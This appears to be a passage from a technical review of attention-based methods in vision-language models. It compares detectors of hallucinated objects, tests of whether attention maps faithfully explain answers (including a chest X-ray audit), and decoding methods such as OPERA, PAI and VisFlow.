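With $\alpha = 0.5$, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53.0% to 25.0%, while the F1 score for naming the objects in the image hardly changed (76.7 and 76.1). The same change in layers 19 to 26 or 27 to 31 didn't help. This is evidence that attention in the earlier layers affects which objects the model names. The useful range of $\alpha$ is narrow, though. At 0.4 the share of captions with a hallucinated object was still 41.6%, and at 0.6 the F1 score fell to 49.3.

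### Equal attention in later layers

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the same model, that too little attention to the image does not cause hallucinated objects. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images and used CHAIR to label the objects as real or hallucinated. In layers 20 to 27, where they found that object words attend most to the image, real and hallucinated objects received similar amounts of attention.

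The two studies measured different layers. Wang and colleagues appear to count layers from 1, since their last stage ends at layer 32 of a 32-layer model. Their range would be layers 19 to 26 if counted from 0, which is the stage right after the one SVAR covers. The two measurements don't contradict each other, because real objects could receive more attention than hallucinated ones in layers 5 to 18 and the same amount afterwards.

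The conclusions still conflict, because equal attention in the later layers can't rule out a shortage in the earlier ones. Equal averages can also hide differences between heads. If one head places 30% of its attention on the image for real objects and 10% for hallucinated ones, and another head does the reverse, the average is 20% for both groups, but a trained classifier could separate them perfectly. Such differences may explain how the network trained on layers 19 to 26 reached an AUROC of 0.87. *MetaToken* (2024), which trains classifiers on attention and other features, also found heads in which the two groups overlapped completely and others in which they differed.

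Cao, Zou and colleagues (*When Looking Is Not Enough*, 2026) give an example of a model attending strongly to the image while making a mistake. They asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The right answer was no, but the model answered yes with a probability of 0.58. Attention to the image stayed high as "yes" overtook "no" in the middle layers, and peaked at the layer that produced the answer.

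This case shows that a model can attend to the image and still be wrong, but one case can't refute a difference between averages. The question is also about position rather than whether an object exists, and a probability of 0.58 indicates little confidence.

Cao and colleagues also examine a larger set of wrong answers on MME, which uses yes-or-no questions too. They worked out the answer each layer would have given. The layer with the most attention to the image had the right answer in only 7.7% of cases. But because the study included only wrong final answers, any layer that agreed with the final answer would score badly.

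The same problem affects their alternative to the amount of attention, which measures how sharply scores differ between neighbouring image tokens. They report that the layer with the smallest differences had the right answer in 43% of cases. Random guessing between yes and no would be right half the time. Without a comparison with correct answers, neither figure shows that the measure can detect errors.

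### Hallucinated objects tend to come late

An object's position in the caption explains much of SVAR's success. Models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and add doubtful ones towards the end. Attention to the image also falls as the caption gets longer. SVAR would therefore be lower for hallucinated objects even if attention were unrelated to whether an object was real.

Chen and colleagues tested this with a detector that uses only the number of tokens before the object's first mention, not the image or the model's internals. The table gives the AUROC on 5,000 COCO images for this detector, SVAR, and a detector that adds up attention to the earlier words of the caption.

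| Model | Position only | SVAR | Attention to earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.793 | 0.771 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.749 |

Token position works better than SVAR in the two LLaVA models, but SVAR is 4 to 5 points better in the three newer models. SVAR therefore probably measures something besides position.

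The researchers then changed the position of objects in captions written by LLaVA-1.5-13B. They deleted all the sentences before an object and recomputed its SVAR, and the new score made the object look less like a hallucination. Deleting sentences also removes their content, so in a second version they replaced the sentences with uninformative text. Comparing the two versions, they attribute about 93% of the change in SVAR to position. This percentage applies only to the change caused by deleting text and doesn't measure how much of SVAR's detection performance comes from position.

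Chen and colleagues ran two more tests on the same model. In the first, they replaced the image with a plain grey one but kept the caption and the labels. SVAR still separated real from hallucinated objects almost as well as before, so it can't have relied much on the picture. In the second, they asked the model to mention the smallest and least obvious objects first. Hallucinations then appeared earlier in the captions, and SVAR's performance fell almost to chance.

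Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, compared attention for real and hallucinated objects at the same position in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used layers 5 to 18, as SVAR does, but averaged attention over only the 20 image tokens with the most attention. Real objects received more attention when all positions were combined, but at most individual positions, hallucinated objects received as much or more.

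This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. In an invented example, real objects score 0.10 early in a caption and 0.05 late, while hallucinated ones score 0.11 and 0.06. If 80% of real objects but only 20% of hallucinated ones come early, real objects average 0.09 and hallucinated ones 0.07, even though real objects score lower at both positions.

Repetition also affects attention to the image. A model often mentions a real object several times but usually mentions a hallucinated one only once, and it attends more to the image at first mentions than at later ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

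In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two groups seem to receive about the same amount of attention in the middle layers too, when position and repetition are equal. This supports Wang and colleagues' view on the amount of attention, and covers more layers than they measured. The evidence is incomplete because an average over the 20 most-attended tokens can differ from the image's total share of attention, especially if some of those tokens are sinks.

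*MetaToken* appears to disagree about position. A word's relative position separated the two groups well in a plot, but it received only a small weight in a regression that also included the word's probability. A small weight can also mean that other inputs contain much of the same information.

Position and repetition are still useful for detection, as long as captions keep their usual order. Zohrabi and colleagues therefore use them openly. One network estimates the probability $g$ that an object is real from position and repetition alone. A second network also receives the attention of individual heads and the model's confidence, and produces an estimate $f$. They balance its training data so that position and repetition can't predict the label by themselves. The combined probability is

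$$p = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

If the second network gives 0.8 but the object comes late and appears only once, so that $g$ is 0.4, the result is 0.73.

They tested the parts of the detector by using it to remove hallucinated objects from LLaVA-1.5's captions. Averaged over three versions of the procedure, 19.4% of captions still contained a hallucinated object with the full detector, 22.0% without the attention of individual heads, and 36.1% without position and repetition. Attention helped, but much less than position and repetition in the caption did together.

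### Detectors that use the pattern of attention

If the amount of attention doesn't distinguish the two groups, its distribution over the image might. Nguyen and colleagues expect attention to form a compact patch when the object is there and to scatter when it isn't. Their attention dispersion score works on the head-averaged map of each layer:

1. Keep the 10% of image tokens with the most attention, and group those that touch.
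2. Discard very small groups, which are often sinks, and add up the attention in the remaining groups to get $m$.
3. Compute the entropy of the attention outside the top 10%, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1, to get $\hat H$.
4. Combine the two as $(1 - m)\,\hat H$.

If the groups hold 0.30 of the attention and the entropy outside them is 0.80, the score is 0.56. If they hold 0.10 and the entropy is 0.95, the score is 0.86, which suggests a hallucination. Unless the attention scores are first rescaled to sum to 1 within the image, $m$ also rises when the whole image gets more attention, so the measure doesn't depend only on how attention is spread within the image.

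They combine this score with a second one, which doesn't use attention and measures how similar the object word's hidden state is to the image tokens it most resembles. A classifier receives both scores from every layer. The table compares the classifier's AUROC on COCO captions with that of a network trained on the attention shares used to compute SVAR. Nguyen and colleagues give two sets of results for that network.

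| Model | Dispersion and similarity | SVAR network, main results | SVAR network, supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

On LLaVA, the advantage is 13 points in one comparison and 3 in the other. The supplement also shows that adding the two new scores to the SVAR network improves it by 2 to 4 points. This gain seems a better estimate of how much the pattern of attention contributes beyond the amount, although part of it comes from the similarity score.

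Another baseline in the study, *MetaToken*, may have been weak. Its classifiers can use a word's relative position, but they scored only 0.57 and 0.72 on LLaVA. Position alone scored 0.83 in the test by Chen and colleagues, although that test used different labels and captions.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, measure how the attention map changes from one layer to the next. Their method, CADMP, averages each layer's map over heads, rescales it within the image and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous layer's map:

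$$K_\ell = \sum_j \tilde m^{(\ell)}_j \ln \frac{\tilde m^{(\ell)}_j}{\tilde m^{(\ell-1)}_j}$$

The result is 0 if the map stays the same. A token whose share rises from 0.1% to 10% adds 0.46, so a few tokens can dominate the sum. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average drift was higher for hallucinated objects, especially in layers 8 to 16.

CADMP then tests whether the word depends on what the model attended to. It takes the attention map from just before the largest change, covers the most-attended 30% of the image with grey, and recomputes the probability of the same word. The probability should fall if the object is real. A small network receives the drift values from all layers, the word's probabilities before and after covering, and the difference between them.

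All the detectors in the next table use the same training and test data, so their AUROC scores are directly comparable. DHCP is a classifier trained on attention patterns. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next word and doesn't use attention.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, captions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE | InternVL-2.5-4B, captions | InternVL-2.5-4B, POPE |
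|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | 0.809 | 0.702 | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.825 | 0.625 |
| DHCP | 0.818 | 0.607 | 0.720 | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.722 |
| Entropy | 0.726 | 0.811 | 0.654 | 0.808 | 0.624 | 0.832 |
| CADMP | 0.874 | 0.814 | 0.826 | 0.825 | 0.871 | 0.811 |

On captions, CADMP beats the best other detector by 5 to 8 points. On POPE, it does about as well as entropy. CADMP also receives the word's probability, so its drift values may contribute little there. SVAR does worse on POPE than on captions in all three models. Reliance on position would explain this, because the answer to a POPE question always comes at the same place. But the questions also differ from captions in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. CADMP's lead on captions should also be checked for reliance on position, because the comparison includes no detector that uses position alone.

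### Decoding the attended regions

Wang and colleagues look at what the attended image tokens represent. For each object word, they take the three image tokens with the most attention in layers 20 to 27 and convert their hidden states into words. If any of these words is close enough in meaning to the object word, they classify the object as real. When the model wrote "suitcase" about a real suitcase, the attended tokens were converted to "suit" and "lug". When it hallucinated a cell phone, the attended tokens came from a blurry patch of ground, and none of the resulting words were related to phones.

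On 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, this check had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.80, compared with 0.65 and 0.72 for SVAR. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so the result can't be compared with those in the tables.

The check uses attention only to select three tokens, and takes its evidence from their hidden states. In the late layers of a model like Qwen3-VL-8B, all three tokens could be attention sinks, and the check might then reject objects that are really in the image.

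The researchers also masked the attended regions and had the model describe the image again, a test similar to the one in the EAZY method. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared. Wang and colleagues attribute those hallucinations to ambiguous parts of the picture, such as a round, shiny area that the model took for a bowl. The other third persisted, and attention moved elsewhere. They attribute these to the model's expectations about the scene, such as that a kitchen will have a microwave. A new description can also leave out an object for unrelated reasons, so the two-thirds figure may be too high.

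### Familiar objects and borrowed thresholds

Some objects are hallucinated far more often than others. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, all but one of the captioning models tested hallucinated a dining table more often than any other object. Models also tended to hallucinate a laptop in pictures with a cat, and a chair in pictures with a dog.

Attention differs from word to word, so a detector trained on the scores of hundreds of heads might learn to recognise that the model is writing "table" and that tables are often hallucinated. Testing on new images doesn't prevent this, because the same 80 object categories appear in training and testing. Testing the detector on categories left out of its training would show how much it relies on recognising categories.

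Detectors also need adjusting for each model. Jiang and colleagues used layers 3 to 13 for Shikra and 3 to 14 for MiniGPT-4, and they acknowledge that choosing the range is somewhat subjective. The cut-off doesn't transfer between models either. The midpoint between LLaVA-1.5-7B's two averages is about 1.5, but in Shikra even hallucinated objects average 5.4, so that cut-off would classify almost every object as real.

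AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks objects, so it doesn't reflect the choice of cut-off. Scores for the same method also vary between studies. A network trained on LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention shares scored 0.90 in the original study and 0.75 or 0.85 in the one by Nguyen and colleagues. Zohrabi and colleagues compare their AUROC of 0.935 with the published 0.90, but the two scores come from different samples of images. That gap is also smaller than the differences between studies of the same method.

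A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many hallucinations. At the cut-off Zohrabi and colleagues use, their detector is 90% accurate on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It accepts 95.8% of real objects, and 92.5% of the objects it accepts are real. These figures imply that about 16% of the objects were hallucinated and that the detector accepted roughly 40% of those as real.

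## Tests of whether an attention map explains or vouches for an answer

Detectors of hallucinated objects use attention as a statistical clue. A heat map shown beside an answer usually suggests more. If a model says the mug is red and the map highlights the mug, a user may draw three conclusions:

- The model needed to attend to the image to answer.
- The answer depended on the highlighted region.
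- The answer is probably right, because the map is sharply focused.

An answer can depend on attention to the image without depending on a particular region, and a region can matter without a sharp map making the answer more trustworthy, so each claim needs its own test. Knockout experiments have shown that answers usually need attention to the image at some layers. Researchers test whether a region mattered by hiding it and comparing the effect with that of hiding other regions. To test whether a sharp map makes an answer more trustworthy, they have to compare maps for right and wrong answers.

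### The dispute over text models

These tests grew out of a dispute about text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text in order and then use one attention layer to weight the words. If the weights measure importance, removing a highly weighted word should change the prediction more than removing others. For film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of removing it was only about 0.3. The correlation with a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, rising to about 0.65 with a network that processes each word separately. In a recurrent network, a word's vector also contains information from its neighbours, much as an image token contains information from the rest of the picture.

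They also searched for different attention weights that gave the same prediction. For one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the output at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They argue that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is therefore misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, while a real model learns to compute its attention weights together with the rest of the model. They also pointed out that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

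In their own tests, they first forced the model to weight all words equally. On a news dataset, this barely changed the F1 score (0.960, compared with 0.964), so the model didn't need attention there and the dataset can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. They then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, although the weights usually couldn't move as far from the originals as in the earlier study. Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating model's weights. The original weights therefore emphasized useful words, even though other weights could produce the same predictions.

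Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. For a question about a mug, an attention map that highlights the mug is plausible, but only an experiment can show that it is faithful.

### Sharp maps and correct answers

Mann and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B are more often correct when their attention maps are sharp. They used 3,090 questions: 1,000 from POPE, 90 open-ended ones, and 2,000 about counting and spatial relations. For each question, they measured the attention map's spatial entropy and counted the separate attended regions.

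Neither entropy nor the number of regions was related to correctness. The correlation was −0.012 for entropy (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the number of regions (−0.034 to 0.036). Even if the correlation for entropy were −0.047, entropy would explain only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

A correlation near zero can hide effects that cancel out, but mixing question types doesn't explain this one. On POPE alone, the two measures predicted correctness no better than guessing in any of the three models. Mann and colleagues examined 100 of LLaVA's errors on POPE and found attention tightly focused on the right object in about 15% of them. In one kind of error, the model attended to a chair but said there was no chair. About 22% of correct answers had scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

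The result applies to raw maps, where low entropy may have little to do with the object. In one example, PaliGemma wrongly answered that a dog wasn't wearing a collar. The entropy was 0.321, which Mann and colleagues describe as sharp attention on the dog. Attention spread evenly over about 1.4 image tokens would have the same entropy, so the map may show a sink rather than attention to the dog. A measure of sharpness that ignored sinks might do better.

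Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for the answer even though its sharpness doesn't predict correctness. But masking removes part of the picture and leaves the models free to attend to the rest, so the test shows only that they needed something in those patches. Hiding any 30% of a picture would probably lower accuracy somewhat, and they report no comparison with random patches, so the result is weak evidence that the patches with the most attention were the most important ones.

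### Hidden states and repeated answers

To see whether attention holds information that entropy misses, Mann and colleagues trained a small neural network on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per question. They compared it with a classifier that receives a single hidden state. They also compared it with self-consistency, in which the model answers ten times with some randomness and the score is the share of answers that match the most common one. The table gives the AUROC for predicting correct answers on POPE.

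| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and number of regions | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Network trained on all attention maps | 0.725 | – | – |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Classifier trained on one hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Self-consistency | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The maps contain some information about correctness, but a person couldn't see it in a heat map. The hidden state predicted correctness much better in LLaVA, perhaps because it also contains what the feed-forward networks add after attention. Mann and colleagues estimate that, at the layer where the image had the most effect, these networks contributed 48% to 82% of the growth in the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. Self-consistency needs no access to the model's internals but takes ten times as much computation. When all ten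 answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time.

The advantage of hidden states depends on the classifier and the benchmark. A linear classifier on LLaVA's last hidden state had an AUROC of 0.620, lower than that of the network trained on attention. Across four benchmarks and three models, the hidden-state classifier beat the probability of the answer in 7 of 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma on the general question set VQAv2, the classifier scored 0.795, while the answer's probability scored 0.892.

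The model's own uncertainty also scored surprisingly poorly on POPE. Entropy over the next word had an AUROC of 0.502 for LLaVA here, but 0.811 when Wen and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark. Different selections of questions might explain part of the gap. Until the gap is resolved, the exact margins in the table are uncertain.

Mann and colleagues also switched off the five neurons that LLaVA's hidden-state classifier relied on most. Accuracy on 200 questions fell from 54.5% to 52.5%, a net loss of four correct answers, while switching off five random neurons changed nothing. Switching off the top ten neurons had almost no effect in PaliGemma and none in Qwen2-VL. A hidden state can therefore predict correctness well even if the model doesn't depend on the neurons used for the prediction.

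*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same models and 3,090 questions and gives the same correlations. It is a second report of these experiments, so it doesn't count as a replication. The two reports differ in places. For example, the hidden-state classifier's AUROC for PaliGemma on the 90 open-ended questions is 0.834 in one and 0.738 in the other.

### When attention finds the right region

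Where attention goes might matter more than how sharp it is. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) measured how much of the attention between image tokens involved the objects relevant to the question. The average was 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for incorrect ones. But if the image comes before the question, attention between image tokens can't depend on the question. Object size could instead explain this large difference, because larger objects cover more tokens and are usually easier to recognise.

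A model can also attend to the right place and still give the wrong answer. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare two photographs that differed in an object's colour, position or presence. In some errors, the attention map missed the changed region. In others, it highlighted the region but the model described the change wrongly. They give examples of both kinds of error but don't count how often each occurred. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also reports that deep layers often focus on the right evidence when the final answer is wrong.

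Total attention on the image was no better a guide to hallucination in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026). Averaged over all layers and heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it didn't differ significantly between 1,000 faithful outputs and 1,000 with hallucinations.

### An audit of chest X-ray models

A wrong explanation can do more harm in medicine, where a heat map over the heart may persuade a doctor that a model has examined it. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) audited three versions of MedGemma-4B, Google's medical model: the original, one fine-tuned in layers 15 to 19, and one fine-tuned in all layers. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, which specialises in chest X-rays, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Their controls were two X-ray classifiers that don't generate text.

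They first compared attention with boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings in 637 X-rays. For the original MedGemma, the overlap between the radiologists' box and the most-attended 10% of the image was 0.037. Overlap was higher for a box shifted away from the finding (0.042), a distant box (0.052) and a box of random size (0.048). The fine-tuned versions followed the same pattern. Attention therefore didn't favour the places the radiologists had marked.

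The next test used 643 X-rays with precise outlines. No method for making heat maps from the vision-language models placed more than 22% of a map's weight inside the outline. Qwen3-VL's most-attended point never fell inside, and LLaVA-RAD's did in only 0.2% of cases. The fully fine-tuned MedGemma did much better, with its most-attended point inside the outline in 42.9% of cases and 21.4% of its attention there.

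Sadanandan and Behzadan count this as a failure because both classifiers pass the same test. But one of them scored 37.5% and 20.9% on these two measures, slightly below the fine-tuned MedGemma. So the outlines are good evidence against Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-RAD, but not against every version of MedGemma.

A radiologist's outline shows what a doctor would use, which may differ from what the model uses. The audit's third test therefore hides one patch at a time and records how much the model's preference for its answer changes. The table gives the correlation between the resulting occlusion map and the raw attention map, and how much of each falls inside the radiologist's box.

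| Model | Correlation | Attention in the box | Occlusion effect in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The MedGemma models depended more on the marked region than their attention maps suggest, and Qwen3-VL depended on it less. LLaVA-RAD had the only positive correlation, but it hardly used the image, giving the same answer without it 99.1% of the time.

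All the correlations are weak, so the safest reading is that attention gave almost no information about which patches affected these answers, not that the models attend to the places that matter least. On a second dataset, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of about +0.05 to +0.06. Hiding single patches is also a limited test, because an enlarged heart covers many patches and the model may still recognise it when one is missing. This could make the occlusion map noisy and push the correlation towards zero.

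A model can use the right region even when no attention map is available to show it. CheXagent, another model specialized for X-rays, doesn't expose its attention from text to image, so the researchers hid the region inside the radiologist's box and compared the effect with that of hiding a random region of the same size. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero on the first dataset, but hiding the boxed region had a clearly larger effect on the second.

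### Hiding what a map highlights

In at least one model, accuracy depended heavily on the regions a map highlighted. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B to break a question into steps and retrieve visual evidence for each. On V\*, the benchmark about small details, its accuracy was 83.8% with the full image, 77.7% when they masked random regions and 36.5% when they masked the same number of highly attended regions.

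The random control makes this much stronger evidence than the masking test by Mann and colleagues. But the map came from a separate module, not from the language model's own attention. Zhu and colleagues had trained this module to find evidence in the image, partly by rewarding it for matching the attention of another vision model. The result shows that the module found regions the whole system needed, but not that the ordinary attention of Qwen3-VL would find them too.

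V\* also suits this kind of test. The relevant object covers a tiny part of the image, so random masks usually miss it, and hiding it leaves the model little evidence for an answer. But a separate object detector that found the object would also pass the test, even if its map had nothing to do with how the model works.

Training can bring attention closer to what a model uses. *CAMAL* (2026) describes image models trained to attend to the outlines of objects. Removing the pixels these models attended to most lowered their confidence more than it did with earlier methods, and adding those pixels raised it more.

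*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* selected the heads that attend most strongly to the described object. In all four models tested, switching these heads off reduced accuracy at locating objects far more than switching off random heads. This doesn't show that the heads' attention maps explain other kinds of answers.

### AnswerMap, an alternative to attention

*AnswerMap* (2026) proposes a map that needs neither attention scores nor access to a model's weights. The method cuts the image into horizontal and vertical bands and shows the model each band separately. For the kitchen photograph, the question for each band would be whether it contains the mug. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's logits for the two possible answers, the probability of "yes" and the value of the map where row $i$ crosses column $j$ are

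$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p^{\text{row}}_i \, p^{\text{col}}_j$$

If the model gives the mug's row a probability of 0.9 and its column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets their product, 0.72. A cell in the same row but in a column with probability 0.05 gets 0.045. An 8-by-8 map takes 16 runs of the model, while hiding each cell in turn takes 65.

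The researchers tested the maps in two ways. They had the model point to the described object and scored how well the map ranked that cell above others, where 0.5 is chance. They also greyed out the highest-valued eighth of the image and counted how many correct answers changed. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-4B. TextVQA is a set of questions about writing in photographs.

| Map | Agreement with the model's pointing | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
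|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Hiding one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-based relevance map | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

AnswerMap did best on both tests. In three other models, its lead over hiding single cells shrank to less than one point on TextVQA, though it still needed only about a quarter of the computation. It also works with some closed models, and the researchers ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol using only the probabilities that the company's interface returns.

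The map's highest value also helps to judge whether an answer is correct. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, and in 223 of these cases the object wasn't there. The highest value separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of 0.833.

However, AnswerMap shows where the model recognises something when it sees one strip at a time and answers a different question, not how it reached its original answer. Any map that locates the object does well on the pointing test, so the deletion test is better evidence that the original answer depended on the region. The method also has trouble with several matching objects. If two mugs are in different rows and columns, the map also highlights the two empty cells where their rows and columns cross.

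### Differences between models, layers and tasks

Attention's poor results in that comparison don't hold for every model or task. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best layer's agreement with the model's pointing was 0.634, well above the 4B model's 0.380. On TextVQA, deleting the most-attended cells changed more than twice as many answers as deleting random cells, but on GQA it changed fewer.

*VisionQ* (2026), which tests vision-language models as judges that compare the outputs of computer vision methods, gives a more favourable result. Attention maps from layers selected for their ability to locate evidence separated the relevant region from the rest of the image with an AUROC of 0.84. The answers also depended on attention to the image, since blocking the question's attention to it lowered the answer's probability by 25% to 35%, compared with 3% to 6% for blocking random text. But about a tenth of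 the image tokens received most of the attention under every prompt, so a map's sharpness would have been little help in telling prompts apart.

*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) examined 1,800 image-question pairs in four recent models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and found that attention gathers disproportionately along the image border. Objects that people ask about are often nearer the centre, so this default placement could help to explain why a raw attention map sometimes agrees with a model's pointing less than a random map does.

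Faithfulness can even vary from one input to the next. *AnswerMap* reports that Song and colleagues (2026) often found that no single attended region was necessary for the answer. This could happen when a shop's name appears on both its sign and its window. If the model reads both, hiding either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that hides one region at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

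## Experiments that redirect attention to improve answers

If a model mentions a chair that isn't in the image because it attends too little to the image, or to the wrong part of it, then correcting its attention while it writes should prevent the error. Several methods try this without retraining the model. Kang and colleagues redistribute attention from sinks, Gupta and colleagues boost attention at single words, and Jiang and colleagues raise logits. Others penalise attention to certain words, reweight chosen heads or remove image tokens. Most tests use LLaVA-1.5 and count hallucinated objects with CHAIR or POPE.

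### Penalising reliance on a few words

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *OPERA*, noticed that hallucinations often begin within ten tokens of a full stop, quotation mark or similar token to which all the following words attend strongly. They suggest that such a token summarises the text so far, and that the model relies on the summary and neglects the image. In captions of 5,000 COCO images, hallucination rates rose with the number of summary tokens already written. But summary tokens accumulate as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come late anyway, so this correlation doesn't show that summary tokens cause hallucinations.

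OPERA uses beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once (five here) and keeps the most probable. For each recent word, it scales up the attention scores the word receives from later words by 50, then multiplies them together. A word that receives 0.04 from each of five later words gets 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, while one that receives 0.01 from each gets 0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.03. OPERA then lowers the candidate's score using the highest product, a penalty that doesn't take attention to the image into account. If the same word keeps producing the highest product, OPERA goes back to that word and chooses a different continuation.

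OPERA reduced the share of Shikra's captions with a hallucinated object from 50.4% to 36.2%. In LLaVA-1.5, the share fell from 48.8% to 44.6%, but choosing the most probable word at each step (greedy decoding) gave 45.0%. OPERA is also slow, taking 1,947 seconds in a comparison in *CRoPS* (2026) where ordinary sampling took 215.

### Raising the logits of image tokens

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, started from another observation. When they removed the image and kept only the words before a hallucinated object, the model often produced the same object again. Their method, PAI, therefore raises the logit of every image token $j$ while the model writes:

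$$s_{ij} \leftarrow s_{ij} + \alpha\,|s_{ij}|$$

Suppose a head can attend to three image tokens with logits 2, 0 and −2, and the exponentials of all the text-token logits add up to 20. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the image logits become 3, 0 and −1.

| Token | Logit before | Score before | Logit after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image token A | 2 | 0.259 | 3 | 0.485 |
| Image token B | 0 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.024 |
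| Image token C | −2 | 0.005 | −1 | 0.009 |
| All text tokens | – | 0.701 | – | 0.482 |

The image's share of attention rises from 30% to 52%. Most of the increase goes to token A, though token C also gains despite matching the query worst. This may help if A is on the mug, but if A is a visual sink, the formula strengthens the sink. *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* raises this objection to methods that amplify attention in proportion to existing scores.

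PAI's effect depends heavily on $\alpha$. In the next table, F1 measures how well the objects in the caption match those in the image.

| $\alpha$ | LLaVA-1.5: captions with a hallucinated object | LLaVA-1.5: F1 | Shikra: captions with a hallucinated object | Shikra: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 46.2% | 75.9 | 56.2% | 74.6 |
| 0.4 | 42.4% | 76.9 | 55.2% | 75.3 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 74.7 | 51.6% | 75.8 |
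| 0.6 | 7.8% | 62.6 | 37.2% | 76.7 |
| 0.7 | – | – | 14.4% | 64.9 |

A value of 0.6 worked best for Shikra but ruined LLaVA's captions. MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens, needed 0.2. Jiang and colleagues' version worked only within a similarly narrow range.

PAI also subtracts part of the prediction the model makes without the image. This subtraction alone can't explain LLaVA's improvement, so changing the attention clearly matters in this model. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the same subtraction, 47.4% of captions still contained a hallucinated object.

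### Choosing tokens and heads

Tang and colleagues argue that a method should adjust attention for only some tokens and heads. Their method, VisFlow, identifies important image tokens by the total attention they receive from other image tokens. Tokens that receive more than a twentieth of the highest total count as salient, and those that receive more than half of that total count as sinks. VisFlow multiplies the text's attention to each group by a chosen factor and rescales the scores to sum to 1. It also weakens attention to the system prompt in heads that focus on it, and attention to other text in some heads of the first eight layers.

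VisFlow multiplies attention to sinks by 20 for POPE and by 0.4 for captions. Tang and colleagues suggest that sinks hold information about the whole image, and say that captions need finer detail. This explanation could be right, but two opposite settings, each matched to a benchmark, are weak evidence for any account of what sinks do.

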